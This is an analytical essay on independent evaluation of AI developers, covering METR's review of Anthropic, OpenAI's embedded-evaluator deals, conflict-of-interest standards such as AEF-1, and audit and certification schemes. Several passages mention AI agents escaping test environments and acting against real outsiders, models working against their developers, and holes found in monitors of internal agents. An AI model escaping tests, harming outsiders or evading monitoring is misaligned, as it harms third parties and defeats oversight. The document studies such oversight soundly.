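METR had much more time for its next large review. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them figures on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with its researchers.

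METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them.

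Inside access changed the estimate slightly. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR calculated 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores, because it included the company's unreleased models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible.

Access mattered more for another finding, which an outsider could not have made from Anthropic's public risk report alone. METR could compare that report, published in August, with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

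Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints, in German, METR's statement of its terms with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they relied heavily on redacted material. The conclusions did rely heavily on such material, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

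Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would speed up other developers, increasing the danger that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a company could give the same reasons for withholding evidence that merely embarrassed it, and readers couldn't tell which it had withheld.

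It is also unclear how unwelcome the findings were to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The criticism of its August report was awkward, but investors may be pleased to hear that a company's research is moving twice as fast. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Cotra, who works at METR, was more critical. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She suggested this publicly even though METR depends on Anthropic for access.

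### The pledges of September 2026

McCandlish described METR's review as separate from a promise Anthropic made during the review. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". By the end of the month, six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment, as the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes.

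These promises left the companies to work out the details. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety protocols. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They were to test safeguards and assess whether models would act in line with human values. Unlike earlier outside testers, they would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work directly and justified this by citing the work's importance and urgency, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*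 (2026). Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Accenture also has a business deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. A harsh report could therefore put that deal at risk as well as the review fee, much as Arthur Andersen's auditors risked the firm's consulting work for Enron if they spoke up. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture referred it to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

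In October, Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to fund their own work. They would pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation, which suggests the pilots would fall short of the full pledge.

### OpenAI's dismissals and the dispute over METR

OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with evaluators when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They went public on 8 October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

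The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes accounts from the fired researchers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was part of his job, and said he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

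OpenAI gave a very different account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, but it did not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

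The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* documents that all three had recently voiced alarm about AI on social media, which fits their suspicion. But Wang wrote that 1,385 other people had signed the same petition to slow development that she had, so signing it was hardly unusual. Sharing confidential information with METR could be a real violation even if the person meant to help the investigation. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people who had annoyed it. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how it treated similar breaches by others.

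The dismissals could affect later reviews whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who knows about a fault but doesn't know exactly what they are allowed to say will probably say less. Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people assumes that those people are willing to talk.

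The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and five weeks later METR was on its list of embedded assessors, though with a narrower task than METR had wanted.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

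Apollo Research published the fullest terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Six of its people will spend four months checking four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

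Apollo Research will publish two reports on the results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

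The rule has a sensible purpose, because one employee's recollection may be wrong. But it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over faults that left no trace in the records. OpenAI now also has a legal reason to be careful about what it confirms, since California sued the company the same week over incidents including the Hugging Face attack.

Taken together, the published terms show that a longer stay does not necessarily bring more freedom to publish.

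| Review | Time | What the developer removed or may remove | What reviewers may tell readers about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | Nothing important beyond the cuts noted in the report, by METR's account | Whether they mattered to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks | Sensitive information, from a public summary that was already broad | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
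| METR on Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | Any non-public information, including most of the key evidence | Whether the conclusions relied on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |

The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of how closely trained models follow human intentions. It will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved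 in advance.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. It will analyse models during training and help to correct them, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An assessor whose owners might sell to the company under review has far more at stake than a fee, though the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

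Many researchers objected that none of this amounted to the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

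OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on its list of approved contacts, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has some reason to be cautious, since AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and METR has also worked inside Anthropic. The list might also protect staff, because an engineer on it has clear permission to talk. Korbak considered talking to METR part of his job, but he says OpenAI cited the way he did it as the reason for dismissing him. However, OpenAI can also use the list to decide whom to suspect if something embarrassing gets out.

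Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, since people who may speak only to approved colleagues and can't read the company's internal messages don't have an employee's access. The restrictions would be easier to accept if OpenAI had presented the pilot as a first step towards the September pledge. According to Mowshowitz, it cited the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

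### When the review itself causes harm

A review can leak secrets, and it can also let an agent act outside the test. Agents acted against real people and organisations during AISI's 2026 test. According to Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Politico, AISI acknowledged errors in its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Developers and testers are now trying to keep models off the internet and to monitor them for unusual activity.

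Usually, a reviewer who finds a fault in an agent can gain from reporting it, while the developer can gain from hiding it. But when the agent attacks an outsider during the review, both may prefer to keep quiet. The developer built the agent and the reviewer built the environment it escaped from, so each could face blame and a claim for damages. The outsider is not a party to their contract and may not know where the attack came from.

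A contract for testing the procurement agent should therefore specify who tells a supplier that the agent has emailed it by mistake, and how quickly. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants much faster reporting of incidents in general. Stead thinks this should apply to governments as well as AI laboratories, and AISI's accident is a good reason to include governments.

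### The evaluators' money and careers

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. METR also needs this access for its own research. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with staff from some AI companies, and that some people involved in the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

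METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to the CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it can probably afford to lose a developer's free computing, but donors can't replace access to an unreleased model.

Investors are also funding evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need financial independence and need to know that they won't lose future work over an unfavourable report.

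In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He writes that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI.

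Bak-Coleman's target is the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to its *Governance* page. In September, the forum published an open letter, with more than 200 signatories, calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman points out that Page Hedley, who runs one of the organisations he examines, previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI research. He also notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

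The second example matters for OpenAI's pilot, which uses both METR and Transluce. Organisations that share advisers and donors may also share assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for. If so, four such assessors would add less than four unrelated ones, just as a panel of similar AI judges adds less than a panel of dissimilar ones.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that the problem is the structure and how the public sees it, whatever the individuals intend. He asks whether people would trust evaluators of oil companies who had similar ties to the industry. He also applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

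These ties have a practical defence. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate, so a strict ban on former employees and their friends would leave very few reviewers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, suggested that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could do some of the work, which would widen the pool.

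Reviewers who have worked in the industry aren't always friendly towards it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Bak-Coleman's map of connections can show that she worked there, but not whether the experience makes her more or less favourable towards the industry.

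Neither the map nor the published cases establish that donors or careers changed any evaluator's findings. The cases do show that an evaluator that receives no fee can publish criticism of a company it depends on, and that companies have cut evidence the evaluator wanted to publish. No published study appears to have measured whether paying evaluators makes their verdicts milder in AI reviews. Comparing METR with Faculty would not answer this. If Faculty's findings about Anthropic were milder than METR's, the reason might be the fee, or it might be that Faculty examined safeguards while METR examined the speed of research.

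## What written standards ask of reviewers

In most of these cases, the developer and the reviewer negotiated their own terms. A written standard sets such terms in advance, so a small reviewer can cite it when negotiating and readers can see which conditions a review met. Several standards and proposals appeared in 2025 and 2026. Some cover the reviewer's ties to the developer, some cover how to run a test or how deep an audit should go, and very few cover the tools an agent uses.

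Developers' own safety policies commit them to little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". A developer could keep any of these promises without using outside evaluators.

### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

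The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, released its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the group's public launch in San Diego, announced it as a new standard for independent evaluations. According to its subtitle, AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations.

Two of its conditions matter most for the reviewer's incentives, and Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes both in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The first is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The second is that the evaluator clearly disclosed any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist then covers particular ties, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

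Under AEF-1, control by the developer therefore disqualifies a reviewer, but most other ties only have to be disclosed. If the testing firm reviewed the procurement agent under AEF-1 and one tester owned shares in the agent's developer, the firm could still do the review as long as it disclosed the shares. The customer would have to decide how much they matter.

The Forum went further in September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five conditions:

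1. Evaluators should have editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact them only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or intellectual property.
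4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The reviews of 2026 fall short of these conditions in several places. OpenAI requires Apollo Research to involve the company before a substantive conversation with an unlisted employee, which seems to conflict with the fifth condition unless the employee list already includes everyone relevant. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty may break the first condition because Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools, but the letter doesn't specify whether a parent company's business counts.

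Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are harder to judge. The company called the removed details commercially sensitive, and the third condition allows redactions for critical interests in intellectual property. But the letter does not specify who decides whether an interest is critical, which may leave the decision to the company.

The first condition also permits a flat fee from the developer, because the amount doesn't depend on the result, but the reviewer may still hope for the next contract. The fourth condition addresses this in principle, but doesn't specify an amount, a period or a source of money.

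The signatories include the heads of Transluce, AVERI and other organisations that could gain access or work if companies agreed to the conditions. They also include academics with less to gain, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan.

### Six objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman tests AEF-1 with a story about a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

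The word "specific" matters because evaluators are much less likely to overlook a direct question than a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. The general duty would cover most of the same facts, but it works only if evaluators recognise their own conflicts. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments greatly underestimated how far their role had swayed them.

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Bak-Coleman points to a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list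 the earlier job.

This objection seems right. A former employee may be fond of old colleagues or may have left in disgust, and a reader can't consider either possibility without knowing about the job. Adding a question about the past four years would take almost no effort and exclude nobody.

One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's link for this goes to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have made the talks public itself. The case shows a gap in the checklist but gives no reason to think METR hid anything.

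This gap is still serious, because a developer about to offer an evaluator a job can reward leniency within weeks. Disclosing the job talks also doesn't show which conclusions that evaluator worked on, which matters if the team is divided. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some internal disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. A standard could require reports to identify those conclusions, or require evaluators to leave a project once job talks begin. The second rule would usually leave a team one member short, which seems reasonable.

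AEF-1 bans the developer under review from controlling the evaluator. Under that clause alone, OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, although another clause would require disclosure of any equity stake. Such an evaluator would have a reason to be harsh instead of lenient, and might also learn a rival's secrets.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. The Forum's later letter partly closes this gap by ruling out reviewers owned or governed by any frontier AI company, including a rival of the one under review, but it is unclear whether a small stake counts as ownership.

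In Bak-Coleman's story, the brother no longer owns the shares but his sister does. AEF-1's general duty seems to cover her holding if he thinks it relevant. A specific question about close relatives would help, but people often don't know what their siblings or parents own, and some relatives will refuse to say. A workable question would cover only holdings the evaluator knows of.

The brother also worries that the company won't invite him back. A better checklist would do little about this, because METR already discloses its dependence on access and is still dependent on it.

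Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But the American rules they cite for those industries are laws and federal regulations, while AI evaluators need a company's invitation. The letter's ban on retaliation doesn't fully protect evaluators, because a company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason, so retaliation would be hard to prove.

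Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such stakes clearly matter when a foundation provides half the evaluator's budget and owns a large part of a developer, but hardly matter when someone with an index fund gives $5,000. A standard could therefore ask evaluators to disclose the holdings only of donors who provide more than a set share of their yearly income, such as 10%. An evaluator can't force a donor to reveal its investments, but it can report that the donor declined.

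Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one. This comparison is a little unfair because AEF-1 also sets operating conditions for evaluations. His criticism of its sources is stronger. He found that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, although medicine has dealt with industry influence for decades.

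### Disclosure or exclusion

Some ties, such as the unsold shares that worry Koivula and Tlaie, may be too common for a standard to exclude everyone who has them. These people may also be the ones who know where an agent is likely to fail.

Suppose 40 people can test payment agents well, and 25 of them have worked for a leading developer in the past four years. If a standard excludes those 25, the remaining 15 can form only two teams of seven. A third developer with an agent to release would have to wait or hire less skilled reviewers.

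The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a compromise for panels that write treatment guidelines, which Bak-Coleman describes. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. For the payment agents, people with ties could run tests while two members without ties on each team judged how serious the faults were. The 40 testers could then form five full teams, which would need ten of the 15 people without ties.

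This arrangement would not remove all bias, because a tester can influence the result by choosing easy test cases before anyone votes. The two people who make the judgement would therefore need the complete list of tests and the records of failed runs.

The shortage of experts is a good argument against broad exclusions, but it does not answer most of Bak-Coleman's objections. The *PNAS* rule he cites sets how far back an author's disclosures must go. AEF-1 could include questions about past jobs, job talks and major donors without losing any reviewers.

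Charnock and colleagues also suggest a contractual cooling-off period to protect developers, whose secrets an evaluator might carry to a new employer. If the clause also kept evaluators from taking a job with the developer they had just assessed, it would weaken the incentive in Bak-Coleman's story. Evaluators would want higher pay for giving up such jobs, and that pay would need a source of funding.

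### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 deals with the conditions of an evaluation, while a separate proposal grades how much confidence an audit can support. That proposal is the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework had 47 co-authors and held that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. It is the paper by Brundage and colleagues cited earlier for its definition of an audit, and it sets out four AI Assurance Levels.

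AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system. For the procurement agent, the testing firm might spend a few weeks examining the agent and some internal documents, then report its findings.

According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an AAL-2 audit should reveal negligence, gaps between stated policy and actual behaviour, and cherry-picked results. For example, the auditing firm would compare the developer's rule on large payments with logs from real customers. It would also ask for tests that the developer ran but left out of its launch documents.

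AAL-3 lies between this level and AAL-4, the highest. AAL-4 requires persistent auditing over years with full access to all internal information, and auditors should be able to detect a developer that is deliberately deceiving them. They might discover, for example, that the procurement agent's developer keeps a second set of logs to show visitors.

The proposal recommends that developers of the most advanced systems adopt AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 within a year. RockCyber, a security firm, notes that the proposal describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. No level currently available to developers is therefore designed to detect determined deception.

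The levels would make the word "audited" more informative. Today a developer can use it for a three-day check of documents or for a long investigation with access to staff. If developers stated the level, customers would know how much the auditor could have seen. However, a high level is not evidence of a good result, because an AAL-2 audit can be thorough and find six serious faults in the agent.

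METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's research had accelerated. No test of the finished model would have revealed this, so the finding shows what AAL-2 might add.

AVERI aims its proposal at the largest developers, and RockCyber advises buyers of ordinary AI products against adopting the labels wholesale. RockCyber suggests they ask whether the assessor saw non-public information or only the public marketing page. The company buying the procurement agent could ask the developer this in one email.

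Deep access also requires technical safeguards for both sides. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts does not by itself give the evaluator access to logs or staff.

### Guides to measurement

Government institutes have concentrated on how to run a test properly. In its best-practice guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring. The group began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and now focuses on the science of measurement. AISI reports that the network's members completed the guide, their first, around a meeting in Seoul, and that they hope it will make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

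The guide grew out of talks in San Diego in December 2025, where members met researchers and companies to look for common ground on automated tests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says the preliminary consensus reflected much of the work of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had just published draft guidance on automated tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2.

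That draft covers how to choose a test, run it, and analyze and report the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, explains that such tests work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less suitable for changing situations or for systems in which a person takes part. Both limits apply to the procurement agent, because the suppliers and their servers change and a clerk confirms some of the payments.

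*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators state why they developed an evaluation, which risks or opportunities it tests for, and the contexts to which its results apply. AISI's and OpenAI's conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra show why it matters to state those contexts.

Better measurement helps honest reviewers and makes some kinds of leniency easier to spot. If a reviewing firm has to list its test cases and how many times it ran them, a customer may notice that the firm never tested an invoice sent from an address forged to look like a director's. But a firm can follow every instruction on measurement even if the developer chose it for its leniency, so reviews need rules about conflicts of interest as well as rules about methods.

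### The European code for external evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under its main commitment on outside review, in Appendix 3.5, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

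There are two main exceptions. A signatory need not use outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also proceed without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" very important. Developers can more easily say that they found no qualified evaluators if the definition is so strict that few meet it, but a loose definition lets them satisfy the code with a friendly firm that has little relevant skill. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of evaluators.

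European officials may get much deeper access than evaluators hired by developers. The AI Act gives the Commission access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In comments on draft rules for using this power, the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted that the draft specifies access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of the running system, as well as every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed this partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over what the Commission may see.

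That would satisfy the access condition in the Forum's letter without requiring an invitation. It would not automatically help a private evaluator with a five-day contract, because the power belongs to the Commission.

The code also deals mainly with models that could cause very large-scale harm, and its duties apply to the companies that provide them. If the procurement agent's developer rents such a model, the model's provider may have to arrange an outside evaluation, but the evaluators would not normally test the agent's payment limits or its invoice server.

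### What an ISO certificate covers

Customers will probably encounter certificates more often than audit reports. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including rules on auditors' competence and audit planning.

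A certification auditor who visits the procurement agent's developer might ask whether the company has a procedure for assessing risks before a release. The auditor would check records to see whether staff followed the procedure and whether someone was responsible for correcting problems. The auditor doesn't have to test the agent itself, for example by sending it a forged invoice. The certificate shows that the company meets requirements for managing its AI work, so it can be valid even if the agent is easy to deceive.

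Certification usually runs in three-year cycles with yearly checks. A developer that releases a new version every month will release 36 in one cycle. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's offices or products, so a customer should ask for its stated scope.

A certificate of this kind has some value. A developer that has no procedure for handling changes is more likely to let a fault through, and a management audit is a sensible way to check whether a procedure exists. But the certificate should not be used in place of testing the agent.

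ISO/IEC 17021-1, the older general standard for certification bodies on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds, is stricter on one point than AEF-1 as Bak-Coleman quotes it. It recognises as a safeguard a gap of at least two years between advising a client on its management system and auditing that client. A firm that helped a developer write its procedures last year should therefore not send the same people to certify them this year.

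### Three sets of terms compared

The table compares the Forum's letter with two more detailed proposals that cover similar ground. One is Charnock and colleagues' plan for embedded assessments. The other is *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which concerns licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. None of the three is binding.

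| Point | Forum's letter | Embedded assessments | Verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by frontier AI companies or other significant business with them; no pay that depends on findings | Terms agreed in advance; the evaluator keeps editorial control | Licensed bodies; the company pays but does not choose |
| Competence | Several organisations, each with relevant expertise | A team that together has the necessary expertise | Expert-led, with approval by an oversight body |
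| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | Similar, with a reason for each refusal | Data, logs and the model |
| Method | The evaluator's reasonable choice, made public | Tests of internal systems, interviews, documents | A check of evidence, with tests, against stated requirements |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction | A detailed report at least every quarter, after limited redaction | Favourable and unfavourable findings, with the basis for each |
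| Repeat review | No schedule | Continuous, with investigations after serious incidents or material changes | After a new version or a significant change |
| Tools | Only as part of the company's systems and practices | Permissions and controls of the developer's internal agents | External tools that materially affect the result |

Charnock and colleagues are the most specific about what a developer must do after a review. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. These steps matter because a developer may fail to act on a report even when the evaluator had excellent access.

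Two cases offer limited support for embedding reviewers. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. The evaluators who later investigated the Hugging Face attack had worse access in some respects, since they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. These cases can't prove that embedding works better than remote testing, but they suggest what a reviewer might miss without access to internal systems.

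### What agents and tool servers would need

The last row of the table is the weakest in most of these documents, partly because agents are harder to test than models. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who called the situation "a mess", told NPR that each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, warns builders against giving a language model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. This warning and the Model Context Protocol's rule on untrusted hints are useful starting points for a reviewer, but neither specifies what an approval covers or when it ends.

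*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that a reviewer's finding apply to a defined service, never to a developer or brand in general. The record would list the version, components, external tools, permitted uses and people with authority over decisions, as well as what the reviewer left out. A finding would not automatically carry over to another customer or workflow.

That last rule allows customers to share review work. If 500 companies use the procurement agent and each needs a full review of 20 working days, the reviews take 10,000 days. If one firm instead spent 20 days on the parts that are the same everywhere, and each customer spent one day checking its own permissions and servers, the total would be 520 days.

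An approval of the procurement agent might look like this:

| Part | What the approval records | What should trigger another review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name and exact version | A new version or a different model |
| Permissions | The accounts and files it can reach, and the payment limit | Wider access or a higher limit |
| Tool servers | Each connected server, its version or hash, and its list of functions | A new server, or a change to an existing one |
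| Safeguards | Filters, and what a clerk sees before confirming | Any safeguard removed or weakened |
| Use | Paying known suppliers | A new kind of task, such as approving new suppliers |

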